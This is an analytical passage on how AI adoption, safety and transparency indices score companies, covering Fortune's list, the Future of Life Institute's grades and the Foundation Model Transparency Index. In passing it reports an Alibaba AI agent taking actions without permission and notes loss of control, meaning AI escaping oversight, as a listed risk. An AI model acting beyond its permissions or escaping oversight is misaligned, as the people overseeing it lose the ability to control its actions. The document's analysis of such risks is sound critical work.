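Executives tend to rate their own companies favourably. IDC asked organisations to describe their approach to AI, then scored them by its own method. Only about one in six of those that called themselves "thrivers" reached its two most advanced stages. IDC's method is only one firm's judgement, but a gap that large is a serious problem for any index that uses self-ratings.

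The problem is worse for questions that depend on a respondent's confidence than for questions of fact. A respondent who says the company has a team that drafts AI policies is probably right. But when the question is whether the company is "fully equipped" to secure its agents, a manager who has never looked for weaknesses may be more confident than one who has found several. Careful companies could therefore score lower on security because they know more about their own faults.

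A score based only on executives' answers probably understates the doubts inside a company. In ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026), 37% of employees but only 23% of executives said that AI raises moral and ethical concerns. More than half of the employees were unimpressed by how their leaders were handling the change to AI. Employees can be wrong too, but they were not simply hostile to AI, since they were more optimistic than executives about its effect on their own job satisfaction.

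The results also depend on which companies and people are included. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2024* (2024) covered only organisations that were already using AI, which left out any company that had looked at the technology and decided to wait. Cisco surveys the people responsible for AI, who know the most about it and have the most reason to report success. ETR focused on a subset of the Fortune 500 because it could not collect complete data on all 500. None of the three publishers gives a response rate in its description of the method, so it is hard to judge how much the companies that did not respond differ from those that did.

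Fortune has peers rate companies, which avoids self-flattery but lets reputation influence the scores. A technology leader at one retailer knows a rival mostly from its announcements, conference talks and press coverage, which includes Fortune's own list. A company that ranks high one year gets more coverage, which may bring it more votes the next. The score carried over from the previous year also makes the rankings more stable. Seven of the top ten companies stayed in the top ten in 2026, but they might have done so on merit, and two editions are too few to separate the explanations.

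Reputation is a particular problem for companies that both build and use AI. *AI came from tech* (Kell, 2025) describes Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as spending tens of billions of dollars a year on models and chips. Fortune ranks them for using AI in their own operations, but outsiders know them much better for the AI they sell. Other scorecards grade their safety practices as developers.

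ServiceNow's and Cisco's surveys are better sources on caution than Fortune's list, though the answers still may not be true. The surveys can cover precautions that outside-in scoring misses, and both vendors include governance as a fixed part of their scores. Respondents are also anonymous, whereas Fortune names companies, and a respondent whose company will never appear in a ranking has less to gain from exaggerating. But as James Malackowski put it in an article by GARP, an association of risk managers, "Self-attestation is not governance." He has an interest in saying so because he co-founded a firm that offers an independent governance score.

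### When the publisher sells the remedy

ServiceNow's report ends by recommending that companies run everything on a single AI platform that "serves as a control tower". ServiceNow sells such a platform and has a product called AI Control Tower. Kotu and colleagues had already found that 66% of Pacesetters used a platform approach, compared with 46% of others. Cisco, which makes network equipment, gave infrastructure the largest weight in its first index and advises companies to invest in infrastructure early.

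None of this proves that either company distorted its results. People who have spent their careers on networks may sincerely believe that networks matter most, and AI does need computing capacity. But a vendor chooses what to count, and it is unlikely to publish an index in which the best companies buy less of its product. It also benefits when most companies appear to need help, and Cisco's top class has never held more than about one organisation in seven.

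ServiceNow sponsors the list but cannot appear on it and takes no part in choosing the companies. Fortune and ETR control the survey and the calculations. But ServiceNow's *Q2 2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) says about 90% of the Fortune 500 are customers, so the list mostly ranks companies that buy from its sponsor. The sponsored pages where Fortune covers the listed companies also carry interviews with ServiceNow executives and commentary by one of them.

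The exclusion covers the sponsor but not other sellers of AI products. For example, *From Pfizer to UPS, the newest members of the AIQ 75* (Kell, 2026) includes Cisco among the newcomers. ETR also has commercial ties. Futurum Group's *The Future of Decision Intelligence is Here* announces that the group has bought ETR and advertises more than 200 Fortune 500 clients.

### What holding back does to the scores

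Higher spending, more agents in production and better opinions among competitors all raise a company's score on Fortune's list. Only respondents whose companies have agents in production answer the detailed questions about them, and Fortune does not explain how it scores the other companies on those questions. A company that keeps its agents in testing for another six months gains no points for the testing, and it loses points if Fortune counts the unanswered questions as zero instead of excluding them.

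ServiceNow's index is more favourable than Evident's to a company that prepares first. With the equal weights ServiceNow used in 2025, a company that lost five points on workflow integration by delaying a project would break even if it gained five on governance. In Evident's index, a company needs 4.5 points on Transparency to make up for one lost on Talent. A long delay would probably also lose a company points for realising value in ServiceNow's index, so it would need a larger gain on governance to break even. ServiceNow's published governance questions cover assessments, policies and teams, so a company can answer yes to all of them without postponing anything.

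Delaying an AI launch loses a company few points in Cisco's index because much of the score measures preparation that can come first, such as a flexible network, clean data and trained staff. But the index also rewards willingness to invest. Cisco described this as a key criterion under the strategy pillar in 2023 and noted that only 27% of respondents gave AI the highest priority in their budgets. A company that decides AI deserves less money than its other projects is less "ready" by that measure, even if it has good reasons.

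None of the published descriptions includes a deduction for harming customers or a credit for withdrawing a faulty system. Harm could still lower a company's score with Fortune, because its competitors vote. If a retailer's AI agent sent thousands of people the wrong refunds and newspapers reported it, its rivals would be less likely to name it as the company that uses AI most effectively. They would probably never hear of a fault that the retailer caught in testing before quietly cancelling the launch.

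## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Unlike the publishers of the adoption indices, the Future of Life Institute grades the companies that build AI models, and its reviewers mark them down for harm. The summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

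### How reviewers arrive at a grade

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows what each domain covers and how Anthropic did.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons | C+ | 2.3 |
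| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for handling more dangerous models | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ | 3.3 |

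Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's 35-question survey, which supplements the public evidence. The seven volunteer reviewers are mostly computer science professors or AI policy specialists, and each grades only the domains that match their expertise.

A reviewer gives each company one letter for a whole domain and does not score the indicators separately. The institute supplies a written scale for each domain. In Safety Frameworks, for example, an A requires clear thresholds and strong accountability, and an F means the company has no credible framework. But the indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can give military use more weight than benchmark scores.

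The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Using Anthropic's published letters, the second step gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The reported score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. A domain score is an average that usually falls between two letter grades, and the institute appears to publish the lower one. A domain score of 2.6 would appear as a C+ (2.3) even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is also rounded down to a C+, although it is only 0.04 short of a B-.

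Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so raising one domain by a full grade, such as from D+ to C+, raises the total by 0.17. High grades can still offset low ones. A developer with an A in five domains and an F in Existential Safety would score 20 / 6 = 3.33, a B+, despite having no credible plan for controlling the most dangerous systems.

Weighting the domains equally also means that the four indicators of Existential Safety count as much as the ten of Information Sharing. If the institute weighted domains by their number of indicators, Anthropic's letter grades would average 2.68. The institute says it highlights existential risk because planning for it is urgent and the leading governance frameworks don't address it explicitly. Someone who thinks such risks are remote would reasonably give Existential Safety less weight, which would raise the leading developers' grades somewhat.

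### The nine results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) graded eight of the nine companies seven months earlier. The table compares the two editions.

| Developer | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Winter 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | -0.07 |
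| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | -0.11 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | n/a |

The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Below Meta, the differences are mostly small, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied.

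Letter grades can make a trivial change look important. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score slipped from just above 2.3 to just below it. Ranks can also misrepresent the size of a change. In its summary, the institute singles out xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, but DeepSeek lost slightly more points and fell only one place.

Even the larger changes should be read with some caution, because two reviewers left the panel between the editions, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Answering the survey may also have affected scores. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only American company that did not answer the winter survey. Meta answered the next one and its score rose, while xAI answered the winter survey but not the next one, and its score fell. But Meta also published a fuller safety framework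 in those months, and reviewers criticised xAI for its chatbot's sexualised images of real people, so the survey is at most part of the explanation.

### What raises a grade

#### Testing before release

Much of the Risk Assessment domain is about whether a company tests a system before releasing it, which the adoption indices barely cover. Reviewers see which dangers a developer tested for, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether outsiders got access before launch.

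OpenAI used the broadest range of outside testers. For GPT-5.5, it used several, including the British and American governments' AI institutes and firms that specialise in biology and cybersecurity. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks, and some testers got a version without the usual refusals. OpenAI pays testers who accept payment, and payment never depends on the result, but the company makes the final decision on what its launch report includes about their findings. It also told the institute that outside testing finished after its staff were already using the model widely. Meta said its outside tests finished before its staff were using its model widely, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none.

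The three leaders all received a C+ in this domain, down from a B for Anthropic and OpenAI. Reviewers complained that no developer had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial measures how much a model helps with a dangerous task by comparing people who attempt it with the model and people who attempt it without. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. Trials with people take time, and a developer that releases new models every few months will be tempted to skip some of them. In this respect, the reviewers' demand conflicts directly with speed.

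#### Thresholds, and SaferAI's ratings

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which abilities in a model would worry it and what it would do about them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, publishes its own ratings of these documents, most recently updated in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's four indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain:

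- risk identification, or whether the company looks for both known and unknown dangers
- risk analysis and evaluation, or whether it turns them into measurable limits
- risk treatment, or which safeguards it applies
- risk governance, or who decides and who can object

SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its ratings with the institute, whose reviewers do the grading. Because the two scorecards use some of the same evidence, they are not independent checks on each other. If both rate a framework highly, both ratings may reflect the same oversight.

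The second indicator comes closer to measuring caution directly than anything else in either scorecard. It measures whether a company has if-then rules, which require a particular safeguard once a measure of risk crosses a set limit. A hypothetical rule might read, "If the model solves more than half of these virology problems, we will not release it until outside experts have failed to get round our filters." Such a rule can stop a launch, and outsiders can tell when the company breaks it.

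Reviewers found that most thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are described in words rather than numbers, which leaves it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI's framework gives some numbers, but it also says that the benefits of a launch may outweigh the risks that a test reveals, and it doesn't name who decides. Reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI's leaders can reject recommendations from its internal safety group, although a board committee can reverse their decision.

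The four developers with no framework (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) received a D- or an F. So publishing a framework is an obvious way to gain points, and a company can do it without delaying anything.

### The weakened promises to pause

Some frameworks once contained a stronger promise, to stop developing or releasing models if safeguards could not keep up. The institute's reviewers criticised four developers for weakening that promise.

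| Developer | Earlier commitment | Current commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones |
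| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold | None |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold, and withhold release at the high one | Continue with mitigations in both cases |

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures could be counterproductive if one company adopts them regardless of what its rivals do. This argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies end up with the most advanced systems.

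The reviewers respond that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both can keep racing forever without breaking their word. Which argument is better depends largely on two things nobody has measured well: how quickly rivals would catch up with a developer that paused, and whether its example would make a pause easier for them or for governments.

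Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies are now planning to release AI systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. His description is harsher than the companies' own documents. OpenAI says that it would relax its requirements only if this did not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would publicly acknowledge doing so. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had increased, while under commercial pressure.

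Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises in early 2026, between the two editions, but their grades for Safety Frameworks went up, Anthropic's from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. The winter reviewers could already have taken the weaker promises from OpenAI and Google DeepMind into account, since OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind had dropped its pause language by the end of that year.

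Both companies had also added a good deal to their frameworks. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports, outside review of some of them and a roughly annual check that it follows its own procedures. Meta added loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human oversight, to its list of risks. The reviewers might well have given even higher grades if the old promises had remained. Still, a company that dropped its firmest commitment and published more detail about everything else got a better grade for its framework. Adoption indices share this weakness, since they can give a company more credit for a document than for being willing to stop a launch.

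#### First place and "not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's retreat also drew criticism outside the index. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

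One of them was Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. He signed this four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible, because the institute said in July that even the strongest performers were far from adequate, and the top score was a C+. A customer who reads only the ranking could easily assume that the company ranked safest of nine is safe.

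The statement is evidence of what its signatories believe, but it is not a test of Anthropic's systems. It shows that coming first has not protected the company from criticism, even from people close to the ranking. If leading a safety scorecard brings a developer little goodwill, the developer has less reason to accept delays to keep its lead.

### What lowers a grade

Reviewers take points off for harm, mostly in the Current Harms domain. They gave xAI an F there, citing the mass generation of child sexual abuse material and the use of its Grok chatbot to "nudify" people, including minors. Meta's D- partly reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Reviewers also cited lawsuits that blame chatbots from OpenAI and others for suicides, though courts have not necessarily settled those allegations.

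How a company responds to an incident also affects its grade. One of Alibaba's AI agents took actions without permission, but reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly and gave it a C-, up from a D+. This is sensible, because penalizing every reported incident equally would give companies a reason to hide incidents.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Reviewers gave the company credit for this, praising its "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance, but they criticised its other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Its overall grade for Current Harms was a B-, the highest of the nine companies. Giving up a contract is more convincing evidence of caution than a policy document, since it costs the company money.

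A widely used chatbot, like a large bank, will appear in more incidents than an equally safe one with few users. The institute also acknowledges that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the real harm, because effects such as the erosion of users' independent thinking or the consequences for education are often hard to measure or to blame on one company. It lists wrongful deaths, concentration of power and environmental damage among the harms its benchmarks miss.

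### Whether holding back can help

No indicator counts launches, users or revenue, so delaying a model does not directly lower a developer's grade. If the developer spends the time on outside testing and publishes the results, its Risk Assessment grade should rise. In this respect, the index is much more favorable to caution than the adoption indices are.

However, none of the 37 indicators specifically measures whether a developer has delayed, limited or withdrawn a model. Reviewers could credit these decisions under risk treatment, which includes controlling access. Anthropic initially restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The Future of Life Institute mentions such restrictions in its introduction, but its list of Anthropic's progress covers the company's framework, evaluations and transparency.

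The way the institute chooses companies creates another problem. It focuses on those with the most capable models, and for this edition it consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced systems, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

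A developer that deliberately stayed a year behind its rivals might therefore drop out of the index. Its customers would no longer see its good grades, and other developers would have one less example to follow. The rule is reasonable, because the most capable models are likely to be the most dangerous and seven volunteers can't grade every developer. It probably has little effect on companies' decisions, since they have far stronger commercial reasons to stay at the front. But the index can't show whether the safest choice is not to compete to build the most capable models.

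### Objections and replies

The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. It tries to choose indicators for which public evidence shows differences between companies, and uses the survey to fill gaps. This leaves out some important matters. For example, developers rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so reviewers look instead at how the companies assess cybersecurity risks.

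Answering the survey does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their total scores differ by 0.01. Z.ai's admission that it had commissioned no outside testing is unlikely to have helped its score.

The institute assumes that official company reports are true, and calls this a significant limitation. It found no developer that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, which could give later editions of the index firmer evidence. However, the auditors will check whether companies follow their frameworks, not whether the frameworks are good.

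The institute says that not fixing the weights lets reviewers use their expertise, but admits that it makes grading less consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. If four reviewers graded each of the six domains, and one of them marked a company a full letter lower in one domain, the company's overall score would fall by 1 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost between the two editions.

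Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. People who study these dangers are the natural choice to grade safety work, but they may be stricter than other experts, particularly on Existential Safety, where no company got more than a D+. Strict grading would affect the order of the companies less than the impression that all of them are failing.

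Companies earn credit for supporting the institute's own activities under two of the ten Information Sharing indicators. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Kulp reports that the institute enlisted public figures, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, to sign the letter.

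The institute's justification is that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That is a fair point, but a developer can be careful and still oppose a ban. A publisher that grades companies on agreeing with its campaign also gives them a reason to distrust its other grades. The indicator has little effect on the results. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.07 to the total. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one to sign, and Z.ai got a D for Information Sharing. At the three top-ranked companies, a few employees signed but no leaders did.

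Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises developers that let customers download and modify their models. It argued that those customers can add the safety controls that suit them and that outsiders can examine the models. The objection has some force for the indicator on whether safeguards survive further training, because a developer has little control over a model it has given away. The developer also can't recall a faulty model, which is a reason to test more before release. But releasing open models didn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework, as it had agreed to do at a summit in Seoul, or from answering the survey. The institute also counts downloadable models in a developer's favour when it assesses support for outside research.

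### Signs that developers respond

The institute's website lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, fit that description, but others do not. For example, the first recommendation for Anthropic is to reverse its retreat on pausing, which could one day mean giving up its lead.

Tegmark told Axios that the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and he pointed to the growing number that answer the survey. In December 2025 he gave Kulp a more concrete example, Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and both changes involve disclosure, which is easier than postponing a model. Five developers have published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute itself notes that legal deadlines in the United States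 and the European Union were approaching. Within months of receiving their winter grades, Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises to pause, so reputational pressure from the index was evidently not enough to stop them.

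## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available record of how developers respond to repeated scoring. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three editions since October 2023, most recently in December 2025. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score how much each developer tells the public about its flagship model. At the launch, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped that the comparison would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

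### One hundred yes-or-no indicators

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, set out 100 indicators, each worth one point. They fall into three domains:

- upstream, or how the developer built the model, including its data, labour and computing power (32 indicators)
- model, or what the model is, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards (33 indicators)
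- downstream, or how the developer distributes the model, who uses it and with what effects (35 indicators)

Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreement by discussion. Before discussion, they agreed about 85% of the time in the first two editions and 89% in the third. Developers then see their scores and can contest them before publication.

Developers earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. In the first edition, a developer with no way for users to give feedback would generally have earned the feedback point by saying so. Because the indicators are weighted equally, publishing a log of changes to a model counts as much as publishing the results of a safety test.

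| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the data | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public information | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the developers | 58 | Hugging Face, ServiceNow and BigCode (joint model), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven reports by developers, six by the researchers | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

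### The rise from 37 to 58

For the second edition, the researchers kept the same indicators and standard for awarding a point, so neither can explain the 21-point rise. But they changed how they gathered the data, asking 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Changes in which developers were scored explain only about two points of the rise. Cohere and Inflection dropped out, and without them the 2023 average would have been about 39. The eight developers scored in both editions gained 19 points on average, and the six newcomers scored about a point below them.

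Most of the rise came from new disclosure. The average developer released previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, still seven points higher than in 2023. Those seven points reflect the change in membership, anything developers had published between the two editions, and any effect of the new method. The new method could raise scores because developers can point to facts in their own documents that the researchers missed or found too vague the first time.

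The researchers scored three developers on the same model both times, which makes their results easier to interpret. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 with Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 with Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 with GPT-4. During scoring, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, a summary of the model's properties and limits. Jurassic-2 was already on the market in 2023, so the 50-point gain shows that AI21 Labs became far more open about the model, not that it had tested the model more carefully before release.

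OpenAI earned its single point for explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was inaccurate. This is a rare example of a company gaining from a withdrawal, although the point was for the explanation.

Some other gains may overstate how much the public learned. The average score on data labour, which covers the people who prepare training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they employed no outside workers for this. Among the other companies, the average was 36%. Developers also chose their own flagship models in 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that a company could have picked its most transparent model instead of its most important one.

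#### Did the first ranking cause the rise?

Being asked for a report seems to have mattered more than having been ranked before, since the six newcomers had never received a public score but did almost as well as the others. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit of facial recognition systems that offers stronger evidence that public exposure changed what companies did. A year after researchers had exposed large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, the companies they had named had narrowed those gaps considerably, while companies tested for the first time still had large ones.

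The comparison isn't conclusive. The newcomers had been able to read the published indicators for months, and companies that volunteer may be unusually open. Some developers also told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. The second edition shows that many developers will disclose more when someone gives them a specific list and a deadline, but it can't show how much they were motivated by the wish to rank higher.

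### The fall from 58 to 41

In 2025 the indicators, the developers and the source of the data all changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. Several became stricter. In 2024 a developer could earn a point with a general description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The researchers also added topics such as synthetic training data and government contracts.

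Nine developers appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about six points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. The 17-point fall in the overall mean therefore breaks down as follows:

2.6 (developers that left) + 6.1 (the nine that stayed) + 8.5 (newcomers) = 17.2

Almost two thirds of the fall comes from the change in which companies the researchers scored. The next table shows the nine that stayed.

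| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | n/a | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | n/a | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | n/a | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

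Developers that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, while those whose reports were written by the researchers averaged 25. The seven developers that wrote their own reports in both years lost less than two points on average, but only because large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five.

Developers that submitted no report seem less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that require public evidence, such as a change log or a downloadable model. Developers that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap in total scores is proportionally much larger, so part of it probably reflects information that the companies without reports could have supplied but didn't.

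Stricter indicators may account for some of the decline among the nine, but they can't explain why companies stopped disclosing some information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These companies did become less open in some respects, but by much less than the fall in the mean suggests.

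### What developers respond to

Developers respond readily to draft scores. In 2025, after seeing their first results, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each and gained almost ten points on average. IBM followed the researchers' sample answers so closely that nearly all of its disclosures had the same format.

Tailoring disclosures to the scoring criteria is less of a problem here than in most rankings, because readers still get the information. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer was the only other developer to give a figure. But a high score can hide how little a developer has disclosed. Writer earned every point for usage data, even though it says it doesn't know how much its business customers use its models or for what. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can earn a point by naming whoever holds the information it lacks.

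Companies can also decline to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses.

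Business customers may influence companies more than the ranking does. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. That would also explain why, of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 but fell behind the other four by 2025, without any obvious effort to recover.

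Legal risk limits what the index can achieve. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7% between the first two editions, while almost all other scores improved. A developer that reveals its data may help people who want to sue it over copyright or privacy. Other developers cite competition. In 2025, Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

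The index has had some success in getting developers to disclose information directly relevant to safety. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 developers described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index.

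### Openness and caution

The index measures disclosure, and a developer can be open about a reckless decision. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, five cover a model's risks and five cover the safeguards built into it. A developer could miss all ten and still score 90. A few others concern caution, including whether the developer discloses the stages of a release and the level of risk at which it would hold a model back. But as the release-stages indicator is worded, a company that released a model to everyone at once could probably earn the point by saying so.

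One indicator does reward testing itself. To earn it, a developer must evaluate a model's risks before release and publish the results when the model comes out, but the results don't affect the score. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it in 2025.

Suppose two developers each find that a new model can usefully help someone make a dangerous virus, and that their filters block only nine in ten requests for such help. The first developer publishes these findings and releases the model the same day. It earns the points for evaluating risks and for reporting how well its safeguards work. The second developer cancels the release. It earns no points for that decision, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index would score it on an older model, if at all. The 2025 index left out developers that had not released a foundation model that year.

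Inflection-1 is the closest to an exception. The researchers scored it in 2023, although they classed it as fully closed because outsiders had no direct access to it. But Inflection already used the model in its chatbot, Pi, so it had restricted the model's release rather than held the model back. The company still scored well below average.

The index does not reward speed. No indicator counts launches or users, and a developer that spends six more months on a model loses no points as long as it releases something that year. It could gain a few points by using the time to test the model and document the results. It could gain many more by documenting its energy use, suppliers and organisation chart, which need not delay a launch.

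### Is transparency a precondition for judging safety?

Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "an essential precondition" for public accountability and effective governance. They cite social media companies, whose secrecy about moderation and data sharing contributed to serious harm, and a Princeton project that exposed online tracking and led some companies to stop invading users' privacy. But they warn that companies often keep bad practices unless the public or a government pressures them, and that some use transparency to distract from more important questions.

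The argument is convincing when the aim is to confirm that a model is safe. A developer's announcement that its model passed a safety test means little if nobody else knows what the test was. In 2025 only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluations. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model's abilities, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the overlap had improved the results.

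People can discover that a model is unsafe even if its developer discloses little. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, but people still noticed that Grok made sexualised images of real people. Outsiders can test any model they can use, though they may find its faults only after the public has started using it.

A regulator or an independent tester could also see confidential results and reach a sound conclusion about a developer that publishes very little. The researchers acknowledge that they count only public disclosure, while the EU's AI Act also provides for disclosure to governments and business customers. Judging safety well therefore requires that someone independent see the evidence, but not that the developer publish it.

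The distinction between transparency and safety would matter less if the two were closely correlated in practice. Seven developers appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 safety grades, and their ranks have a correlation of 0.71. Anthropic came first of the seven on both, but xAI came last on transparency and fourth on safety. Seven companies are too few to establish much. The institute's reviewers also rely heavily on what developers publish, so the two rankings would probably agree to some extent even if open companies were no safer than secretive ones.

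A total score also doesn't show which disclosures would help someone judge safety. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) recommend starting with who will read a disclosure and what they will use it to decide. Both have ties to the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations. Their example is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Its cases include a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and security teams can act on such a report. In the transparency index, disclosing misuse incidents is worth one point, the same as disclosing how much water a developer used to train its model.

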